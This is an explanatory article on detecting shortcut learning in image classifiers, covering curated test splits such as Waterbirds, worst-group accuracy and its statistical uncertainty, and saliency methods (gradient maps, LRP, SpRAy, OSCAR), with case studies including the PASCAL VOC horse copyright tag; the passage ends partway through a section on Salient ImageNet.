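# Detecting shortcut learning with curated test splits and saliency maps: how each works, what it costs and what it misses

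## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test set misses it

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a model gets the right answers from the wrong evidence. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels people have attached to a collection of images or texts. The model can use anything that separates the labels in that collection, whether or not anyone meant it to. One classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's copyright tag, and a pneumonia detector picked up which hospital had taken the X-ray.

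Developers normally test a trained model on a random held-out split, meaning examples they set aside at random from the same collection before training. A model that uses a misleading cue passes this test because the cue matches the label about as often in the held-out examples as in the training examples. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same sort, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars), and a network using any of them would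 do equally well on more images of the same sort.

### Correlations in the world and in the collection

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation as a correlation between the label and any feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Spurious correlations exist in the data, and a shortcut appears when a particular model bases its decisions on one.

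The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so a watery background would correlate with the label even in a perfect sample of the world. The survey's term for this is a world-induced correlation. Now suppose that one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them, while the landbird pictures carry no signature. The signature would correlate with the label only because of how people gathered the pictures, which makes the correlation sampling-induced.

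The difference affects which test to choose. A second collection, taken by other photographers, would probably lack the signature, so an external test set (test data from another source, not built around any particular cue) has a fair chance of exposing a model that relies on it. But ducks sit on water in almost everyone's photographs, so testing for reliance on a world-induced correlation usually means finding exceptions or creating them. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a spurious correlation can be perfect, in which case there are no exceptions to find.

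### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) created the exceptions artificially, in a dataset called Waterbirds. They took bird photographs that came with an outline of each bird, labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird", then cut the birds out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The water backgrounds were oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training data, 95% of the birds in each class got the matching background and 5% got the other one. The background is a planted shortcut, meaning that the experimenters added it themselves and know exactly how strong it is.

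A label and a value of the suspected cue together define a group, so two labels and two backgrounds make four. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

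A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, can still score well on an ordinary test set. On a random held-out split with the same proportions as the training data, it is right about every image whose background matches the bird, which is 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 out of every 4,795, or 95.0%. Answering "landbird" every time would score 76.8%, so the classifier appears to have learned to tell the birds apart. A classifier that uses only the bird and errs on one image in twenty gets the same score. But the background classifier is wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

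Real networks show the same pattern in a less extreme form. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. If that group was the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training data, misclassifying two fifths of them lowers the average by only about half a percentage point. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because the network had fitted the exceptions too.

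They also compared two networks trained for a single pass through the data. The first, trained in the ordinary way to minimise the average error, had 93.8% average accuracy but 6.7% accuracy in its worst group. The second, trained to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst, had 93.2% average accuracy and 86.0% in its worst group. Someone choosing between them by average accuracy would pick the first, which misclassifies 93 of every 100 images in its worst group.

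Sagawa and colleagues had balanced the test set so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. To compute these averages, they weighted each group by its share of the training data, which gives the figure a random held-out split would have estimated. Researchers still report Waterbirds results this way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does so, and also tests on a version of the dataset with corrected labels.

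### Worst-group accuracy and how far to trust it

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. For a model $f$, a set of groups $G$, and $n_g$ test examples in group $g$,

$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in G}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}\,[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The background classifier above scores 95.0% on average and 0% on this measure.

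The trouble is that the worst group is often also the smallest. An accuracy $\hat\theta$ measured on $N$ independent examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N}$, and the textbook 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against that interval when examples are few. If a model gets everything right, or everything wrong, the formula gives a width of zero, which amounts to certainty from a handful of cases. With two examples and one correct answer, it runs from −19% to 119%. They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. Worked out for three sizes of the smallest group, it gives:

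| Examples in the group | Standard error if half are correct | 95% interval if half are correct | 95% interval if all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 points | 9% to 91% | 34% to 100% |
| 20 | 11 points | 30% to 70% | 84% to 100% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 43% to 57% | 98% to 100% |

Two examples are too few to estimate a model's accuracy on a group. A model that is right on about 60% of the group will get both examples right 36% of the time, making its accuracy look perfect. Twenty examples are enough to detect a collapse like the 6.7% above, but not to rank two models ten percentage points apart. Differences of that size start to be detectable with two hundred examples.

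This is why Sagawa and colleagues balanced their evaluation data. A validation set of 1,199 images with the training proportions would have held about 14 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on those images would have had a standard error of 13 points. The balanced test set has 642 waterbirds on land, which reduces the standard error to under 2 points. They note that they could balance the data only because they were making the images themselves. They could not do this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they also used, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue. Its test split has 19,962 pictures, of which 180 show blond men.

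Taking the minimum accuracy across groups adds its own error, because the group with the lowest score is partly the unluckiest one. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of four groups, and each group has 20 test examples. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 83%, so one group will look weak even though the model does equally well on all four. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found the same effect in simulations of several measures of the gap between groups, all of which overstated the true gap on average.

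The examples within a group also vary, so accuracy on "waterbirds on land" depends on which waterbirds the group contains. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the rare groups of Waterbirds, most of the training methods it compared lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy.

### Saliency maps and curated splits

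A saliency map scores each part of an input by its contribution to the model's output. The plainest version comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If the score for a class were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would say how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates the class score $S_c$, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The map takes their absolute size and, in a colour image, keeps the largest of the three colour channels $k$ at each position:

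$$M_{ij}=\max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|_{I=I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network produces the whole saliency map, and it needs no labels beyond those used in training. If the bright pixels lie on the lake in many pictures of ducks, a person inspecting the maps suspects that the model relies on the background. The map shows where a small change to the image would change the score most. It does not show which property of the lake matters, such as its colour or texture, or what the model would predict if the lake were removed. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to fall on the object and used the maps to locate objects in photographs. Someone looking for shortcuts can't assume this, because they are trying to find out whether the model uses the object at all.

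A curated split consists of test data that people have chosen, written or edited so that a particular cue no longer predicts the label. The balanced Waterbirds test set is one. Suppose that the cue agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the ordinary data, and that a model's accuracy is $a$ where they agree and $b$ where they disagree. On a random held-out split the model scores $\rho a+(1-\rho)b$. On a split with equal numbers of both it scores $(a+b)/2$. The drop from one to the other is

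$$\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)(a-b).$$

A model that does equally well with and without the cue loses no accuracy. The background classifier has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so with $\rho=0.95$ its accuracy drops 45 points, from 95% to 50%. Another test uses counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one chosen respect, such as the same duck on a lake and in a forest. If the model's answer changes, the bird cannot be the reason for the change, because it is the same in both images.

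The two methods can disagree about the same model. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) trained a range of models on Waterbirds, scored their saliency maps, and measured their accuracy on a test set with the backgrounds flipped. The model with the best saliency score had the worst accuracy on the flipped images. This result comes from one dataset and one way of scoring maps, but it is reason enough not to treat a reassuring saliency map as proof that a model doesn't rely on a shortcut.

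### Whether a cue is irrelevant, and whether the model uses it

A saliency map or a drop in accuracy can't establish whether a cue is spurious. In Steinmann and colleagues' example, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction if the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious. In statistics the word means that a correlation is not causal, but 12 of the 287 papers they coded used a causal definition. Far more used the criterion of whether the correlation would hold on other data (126 papers) or whether the feature was relevant to the task (104), and others used social harm or how a human would do the task. These standards can conflict. For example, the correlation between water and waterbirds generalises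 quite well, but water is still irrelevant if the task is to recognise the bird.

So a person has to judge whether a cue ought to matter, and the two methods differ in when that happens. Whoever builds a curated split has to decide beforehand that a cue ought not to matter, because the split is designed around that decision. With a saliency map, the reader can wait to decide until the map highlights something, but must then recognise what it is.

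A strong correlation between cue and label doesn't mean that the model uses the cue. A network that receives only greyscale images, for example, cannot exploit a link between colour and label. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the positional shortcut in their star-and-moon images, because its design treats all positions in an image alike. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) name three things that should determine how much a spurious correlation matters: how often the cue and label occur together, how easily the model can learn the cue, and how easily it can learn the intended target. Only the first can be counted in the data without a model.

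To capture the other two, they trained each network twice, once normally and once with extra weight on the rare groups, and compared how well the two versions predicted the labels in the worst group. The log of the ratio of the likelihoods was 1.32 for Waterbirds, so ordinary training did real harm there. It was 0.22 for a set they assembled of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, in which geography goes with the label but is hard to tell from the picture. The Waterbirds figure fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, even though the backgrounds still went with the same birds. Counting how often ducks appear on water therefore identifies a shortcut that a model could take, but finding out whether it did requires testing the model.

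### What detection costs

The cases in the following sections differ in how much labour, expertise, new data and computation they required. The labour includes hours of looking at maps, marking cues in images, or writing and editing test examples. Steinmann and colleagues observe that users are often reluctant to label or check large numbers of samples, and most of the detection methods they survey depend on people at some point. Expertise is scarcer than labour. Anyone can tell a lake from a forest, but it may take a radiologist to say whether a mark on a chest film has anything to do with disease. New data were easy to produce for Waterbirds because the outlines of the birds already existed, but they are not easy to produce for most tasks. Most methods need little computation. A gradient map takes one backward pass and a test example one forward pass, and the computation grows mainly when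 a method requires retraining the model.

A check for shortcuts can also be wrong, either by missing a shortcut the model uses or by raising a false alarm about a cue it does not use. Curated splits can produce false alarms when the editing disturbs more than the cue. *SpurLens* (2025) showed Waterbirds images to multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, and asked whether each image showed a waterbird. None of the models had been trained on the dataset, but all of them did worse when the background did not match the bird. *SpurLens* interprets the gap as a sign of real spurious correlations, but acknowledges that such models may also err because a bird pasted onto a forest looks unlike anything they were trained on.

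How much each method can miss depends on what people know when they start. A shortcut is known if the person looking for it has named the cue beforehand, and unknown otherwise. The Waterbirds shortcut is fully known, and all the figures above depend on that, because the four groups, including the worst one, can't be defined without naming the background. Naming a closely related cue may sometimes be enough. In an experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender label from their group-based training and instead supplied whether the person wore lipstick, plus four attributes chosen as distractors. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% with ordinary training.

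Trying to cover unknown shortcuts by naming every cue one can think of isn't practical, because each yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. Those five attributes and a two-way label made 64 groups. Ten yes-or-no cues would make 2,048, and the 5,794 test images of Waterbirds would average fewer than three per group. With so few images, a model that is wrong more often than right could still get a perfect score on a group, as the table of intervals shows.

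## The horse classifier that read a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object, such as boats, cats and horses. Computer vision researchers used it as a benchmark for years without noticing that many of the horse pictures carry the same copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes how saliency maps exposed the tag. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.) The researchers were comparing how two classifiers reached their answers, and on some horse pictures one classifier's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, away from the horse.

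That classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design than the other model, a deep neural network. It describes small grey-scale patches of a picture by the edges in them, compares the patches with a learned vocabulary of 256 patch types, and passes the result to a linear classifier. The deep network was first trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object in ImageNet. Lapuschkin and colleagues then adapted it to PASCAL VOC, a much smaller collection.

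The two models scored almost the same on horses. The Fisher vector model had an average precision of 80.5% and the network had 81.6%. Average precision is high when a model ranks the pictures with horses above the rest. Across all twenty classes, the network scored 72.1% and the Fisher vector model only 60.0%, so horses looked like one of the older model's strengths.

About a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test sets had the tag. The tagged images all came from one horse-themed website, which makes this a sampling-induced correlation much like the photographer's signature in Steinmann and colleagues' bird example.

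Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed the shortcut with counterfactual pairs. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model labelled it "horse". These edits were easy only because the maps had already shown where to make them.

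The researchers attribute the difference between the models to their design and training data. The Fisher vector model summarises eight areas of each picture separately, including each quarter, so its classifier can give heavy weight to whatever regularly appears at the bottom left. The network had already been trained on many horse-like animals in ImageNet, which has separate classes for "sorrel" and "zebra", and needed only fine-tuning. The Fisher vector model also recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

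Many of the other horse pictures came from show-jumping events, and the maps suggested that the Fisher vector model also relied on the hurdles. After identifying both cues, Lapuschkin and colleagues could split the horse test images by each one and compare how many horses the models detected. The Fisher vector model found considerably more horses in pictures with the tag, while the tag had little effect on the network. Both models did better on pictures with hurdles, but the network probably wasn't relying on the hurdles themselves. Its maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees and left the hurdle dark. Horses at a hurdle tend to face the camera in mid-jump, so splitting the pictures by hurdle also splits them by pose. Editing the hurdles out, as with the tag, would test this more directly than the maps do.

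### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The gradient map described earlier shows where a small change to the picture would change the score most. LRP instead divides the model's score among all the pixels, and each pixel's share is called its relevance.

The picture first goes through the network in the usual way, and the program records how active each neuron becomes. The output neuron then receives a relevance equal to the score $f(x)$. Working backwards one layer at a time, each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, typically the activation of $i$ times the weight between them, then neuron $i$ receives

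$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

For any one neuron $j$ the fractions add up to 1, so it gives away exactly as much relevance as it received. The total therefore stays the same in every layer, and the relevances of the pixels $p$ add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(x).$$

This property, called conservation, lets someone add up the relevance within a region, such as the bottom left corner, and read the sum as that region's share of the score.

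Take a toy network with three inputs, which stand for the tag (value 1), the horse (value 2) and the grass (value 1). Hidden neuron A computes 3 × tag + 0.5 × horse = 4. Hidden neuron B computes 0.5 × horse + 1 × grass = 2. The horse score is A + 0.5 × B = 5. Going backwards, A contributed 4 of the 5 and B contributed 1, so they receive relevances of 4 and 1. Three quarters of A's activation came from the tag and one quarter from the horse, so the tag receives 3 and the horse 1. B splits its relevance evenly, giving 0.5 to the horse and 0.5 to the grass. Setting the tag to zero and repeating the calculation gives the second row:

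| | Tag | Horse | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, tag present | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Relevance, tag removed | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient, in both cases | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | – |

The gradient is the same whether or not the tag is there, because adding a tag always raises the score by the same amount. When the tag is removed, its relevance disappears and the score falls by exactly the 3 points that LRP had assigned to it. The match is less exact in real networks, because removing part of a picture switches some neurons on or off. But in the tagged horse picture that Lapuschkin and colleagues edited, the relevance in the corner disappeared and the rest of the map didn't change.

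The plain rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Practitioners therefore use variants, including one that adds a small constant to the denominator and another that redistributes positive and negative contributions separately. For the Fisher vector model, Lapuschkin and colleagues also had to spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which made the maps coarser than the network's. Like a gradient map, an LRP map takes little computation. Having people look at the maps takes more effort, and Lapuschkin and colleagues call it laborious and costly.

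### How many maps someone has to read

A map can only reveal a cue that is in the picture. On the four fifths of horse images without the tag, the Fisher vector model's maps highlight hurdles, riders or horses, and someone who happened to read only those would never learn about the tag. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the images in a class carries the cue, and that a person reads $n$ maps chosen at random. The chance of missing the cue every time is $(1-p)^n$. To meet it at least once with 95% probability, the person needs

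$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

A bright corner in a single saliency map is easy to dismiss as noise, so the table also gives the number of maps needed to see the cue three times.

| Share of images with the cue | Maps to meet it once | Maps to meet it three times |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,294 |

The copyright tag was therefore easy to find, since fourteen horse maps would probably have included at least one image with the tag. If a cue appeared on only 1% of the images, a reviewer would need 299 maps for one class and 5,980 for all twenty classes of PASCAL VOC.

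These are minimum numbers, because they assume that the reader recognises the cue whenever it appears. Blinded user tests could measure how often people do so without being told what to look for. A tag in a corner is separate from the horse, so a saliency map can distinguish the two. When two cues occupy the same pixels, such as the texture and colour of a background, the map highlights the same area for either one, and the reader can't tell which the model uses.

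Averaging all the maps of a class is quicker than reading them one by one. It worked for the Fisher vector model, whose average horse map was bright at the bottom and bottom left. But averaging hides a cue that is rare or changes position between pictures.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar saliency maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Images that the model classifies by the same cue should have similar maps, even if the pictures look nothing alike.

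The program first computes an LRP map for every image of a class and shrinks it, in their experiments to a grid of 20 × 20 cells. It then builds a similarity graph, in which each map is a point and a line joins two maps if one is among the other's nearest neighbours. They set the number of neighbours to the logarithm of the number of maps. The graph can be written as a matrix $W$, where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if a line joins maps $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of lines, the program forms the graph Laplacian $L=D-W$ and computes its eigenvalues. (The experiments used a normalised version of the same matrix.)

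The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate clusters. Take four maps, with a link of strength 1 between maps 1 and 2 and another between maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two pairs. Real clusters are rarely completely separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump from the second to the third still indicates two clusters. SpRAy uses this jump, called an eigengap, to estimate the number of clusters.

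The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues then give each map a short list of coordinates, called an embedding, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups the maps by these coordinates. Finally, a person looks at the maps and pictures in each cluster and decides what they have in common and whether it should matter for the task.

SpRAy produced four clusters for the Fisher vector model's horse images. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles, and the other two contained the copyright tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, because the tag covers so few pixels. Of the twenty classes, horses had the most distinctly clustered maps for this model and boats came second, so a person checking the classes in that order would have started with two in which the model did rely on the wrong feature.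 Comparing the two models' accuracy class by class would have pointed to birds, dogs and sheep instead.

By then, though, the researchers knew about the tag from reading single maps, so the horse result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. There is better evidence in the neural network, where SpRAy also found a shortcut that they had missed when they inspected maps for all twenty classes by hand. It separated out a small group of aeroplane pictures whose maps were bright along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane against a clear sky, this adds smooth blue bands, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

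To check this, they made the pictures square in other ways. Filling the bands with random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while sky blue lowered it much less than random colours did. Bands of plain, sky-like colour also raised the aeroplane score of pictures with no aeroplane. The effect was larger with bands at the top and bottom than at the sides, as expected if the network had learned it from pictures of the sky.

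An external test set might well have missed this shortcut, because the researchers' code would have padded the new photographs in the same way. A summary measure that Lapuschkin and colleagues computed for each class did miss it. They divided the average relevance outside the labelled object by the average relevance inside it, and this ratio was low for aeroplanes because the network mostly used the aeroplane itself and the border only added to the score.

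### Delzer and Bender's reproduction with few exceptions

In both of these cases the cue produced a distinct pattern in a fixed part of the picture. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried SpRAy under harder conditions. They mainly wanted to compare methods for correcting models that have learned a shortcut. Most of these methods need group labels, so someone has to know for every image whether the cue is present. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce these labels, which is a stricter test than whether it draws a person's attention to the cue.

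They used five datasets and trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on each. For every dataset except Follicles they made two versions of 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in one class have one value of the cue and 98% of the images in the other class have the opposite value. Each class then has only 10 exceptions, 8 in training and 2 in validation. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and only the other has the 98/2 imbalance. Follicles, a set of 1,507 microscope images, kept its natural proportions. The table gives the accuracy of the uncorrected models, for the symmetric version where there are two:

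| Dataset | Task | Cue | Validation accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 1.8% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark | 94.0% | 7.3% |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 38.2% |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's slides | 99.0% | 9.2% |
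| Follicles | Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 48.1% |

As with Waterbirds, the models did well on data that shared the training correlation and badly in their worst groups.

SpRAy's labels were good only for Squares. The next table covers the rare groups in the 1,000-image datasets. Its counts are calculated from the group sizes and the percentage of correct labels in each group, which Delzer and Bender report.

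| Dataset and version | Class | True exceptions | Images SpRAy labelled as exceptions | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
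| Camelyon17, symmetric | Healthy | 10 | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Tumour | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Tumour | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | Smiling | 10 | No usable labels | – |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | Blond, and not blond in the symmetric version | 10 per class | No usable labels | – |

(According to one sentence in the paper, the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling was the one that failed, but the paper's tables and figures include results for that version.) In the evenly split class of Camelyon17, SpRAy's two groups were 71% and 65% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. For Follicles, the two less common groups were 76% and 63% correct.

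The poor result for CelebA Smiling surprised Delzer and Bender, since SpRAy's best-known success was also with a watermark. But the copyright tag was either present or absent, while their watermark is on every picture and varies only in opacity, so the maps differ by degree. With ten exceptions per class, there may also have been too few similar maps to form a cluster.

Gender in CelebA Blond is harder still. A network can infer it from beards, make-up, hairstyle or the shape of the chin, so pictures that share the cue may not have similar saliency maps. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for either version. The shortcut still did harm, as the uncorrected models classified only 38% and 41% of the images in their worst groups correctly.

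Even the usable labels took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never produced acceptable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They also had to try maps from different layers of the network. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares, and one of the last two layers usually worked best for the other datasets. Maps that made sense to a person often clustered badly on CelebA, while poor-looking maps clustered well on Squares.

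Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, so they could tell a good clustering from a bad one. They doubt that someone without that knowledge would have arrived at the same groups. This weakens the case for using SpRAy to find unknown shortcuts, because a person who doesn't know the cue has no obvious reason to prefer one of the many possible clusterings.

However, the study's scoring may count some discoveries as failures. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped a few images by a black bar that covers part of the picture and happened to appear only in the healthy class. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. The study scored both as failures because SpRAy was supposed to find the colour cast and gender, respectively, but either could be a real shortcut that nobody had planned. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the models relied on these cues, because they had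 no labels for them. Editing out the black bar would have been a simple test, like the one with the copyright tag.

### What bad group labels do to model selection

The labels also matter when a developer must choose among several corrected models. Delzer and Bender averaged the validation accuracies of the four groups and chose the model with the highest average. When a rare group has two images, a single prediction changes this average by 12.5 percentage points, so the model that scores highest in a search through many settings may have done so by luck.

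This happened even with correct labels. One correction method, P-ClArC, estimates the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue and removes it at a chosen layer. On the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, correcting at layer 1 looked best on the validation data, but correcting at layer 6 worked best on the test data.

Wrong labels made model selection worse. RR-ClArC, a related method that retrains the model to be insensitive to the cue, reached an average group accuracy of 68.7% on the symmetric CelebA Smiling test data with the true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy's. One of the twenty candidates that scored best on validation would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels, so the correction had worked, but the mislabelled validation images led to the wrong pick. On Follicles, selection with SpRAy's labels was little better than random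 choice, and the chosen RR-ClArC model scored 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the model it was meant to improve.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses no group labels, did best overall, with the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine dataset versions, including both versions of CelebA Blond. It generates small edits to a picture that change the model's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If the prediction switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" when only the watermark gets darker, the teacher rejects the new prediction, and the edited picture joins the training data with its old label. A person can also compare the two pictures to see what changed, which reveals the shortcut. The method required the most computation, and the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. It brought no improvement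 on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why, because judging whether an edited tissue image is realistic takes expertise in pathology.

### OSCAR and cues that people cannot see

SpRAy relies on a person to recognise what the maps in a cluster have in common, which fails if people can't see the cue. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians can't generally say which features indicate it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called OSCAR for such cases. It replaces the person's judgement with a comparison between three models.

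The model under test predicts the label, say Alzheimer's disease. A baseline model predicts the same label but learns from data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes. A third model predicts sex. OSCAR divides every image into regions, which can be grid squares or parts of an anatomical atlas, and ranks them by their average score in each model's saliency map. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images to get one ranking per model. If the model under test relies on features linked to sex, its ranking should resemble the sex model's more than the baseline's ranking does.

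The baseline is necessary because two models can look at the same region for different reasons. A model that predicts hair colour and one that predicts gender may both look at the hair, and this doesn't make the first one biased. A partial correlation can remove what two rankings share with a third. Suppose that the tested model's ranking correlates 0.7 with the gender model's and 0.8 with the baseline's, and that the gender model's correlates 0.6 with the baseline's. The partial correlation is then

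$$\frac{0.7-0.8\times0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.6^2)}}\approx 0.46,$$

so some of the resemblance remains after allowing for the regions that the task itself requires. OSCAR uses permutation tests, which compare the observed correlations with those from shuffled data, to judge whether such a result could be due to chance.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three pairs of label and attribute: hair colour and gender in CelebA, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. They report that the correlations were stable across repeated training runs and reflected how strongly the attribute was associated with the label in the training data. The evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and two models can rely on the same region without using the same feature.

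OSCAR needs training images labelled for the suspected attribute, enough data to build a balanced training set, and two extra models. It doesn't need an outline of the shortcut or a person who can see it. It can therefore locate an unfamiliar visual cue in an image, but only if someone has already named the attribute behind it. To run OSCAR on the PASCAL VOC horses, a developer would first have had to label pictures as tagged or untagged, and so would already have known about the tag. SpRAy found the blue borders around the aeroplanes without such a label.

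## Reading the features of a thousand ImageNet classes

ImageNet's standard training set has 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 photographs in each, which makes reading saliency maps one at a time impractical. To have a 95% chance of seeing a cue that appears in 1% of a class's images, a person would have to read 299 maps, or 299,000 for all the classes. SpRAy would reduce the reading by grouping similar maps, but two teams working on ImageNet instead inspected the internal features from which a network calculates its score for each class.

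### Five features per class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, started from the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neurons. The score for a class is a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant, so it is easy to calculate what each neuron adds. The importance of neuron $j$ for class $i$ is

$$IV_{ij}=\bar r_j(i)\,w_{ij},$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the neuron's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the neuron and that class. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important neurons for each class. Their network was a robust one, meaning that its training had taught it to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The neurons of robust networks more often respond to things that people can recognise.

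They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge what each neuron responded to. A worker saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the images altered to activate it even more. The altered copies helped when a heatmap covered two things at once. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The worker also saw the name and definition of the class and three example photographs. The worker then said whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason.

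Five workers judged each neuron. Singla and Feizi labelled the feature spurious for that class if at least three workers chose "separate object" or "background", and core if at least three chose the main object.

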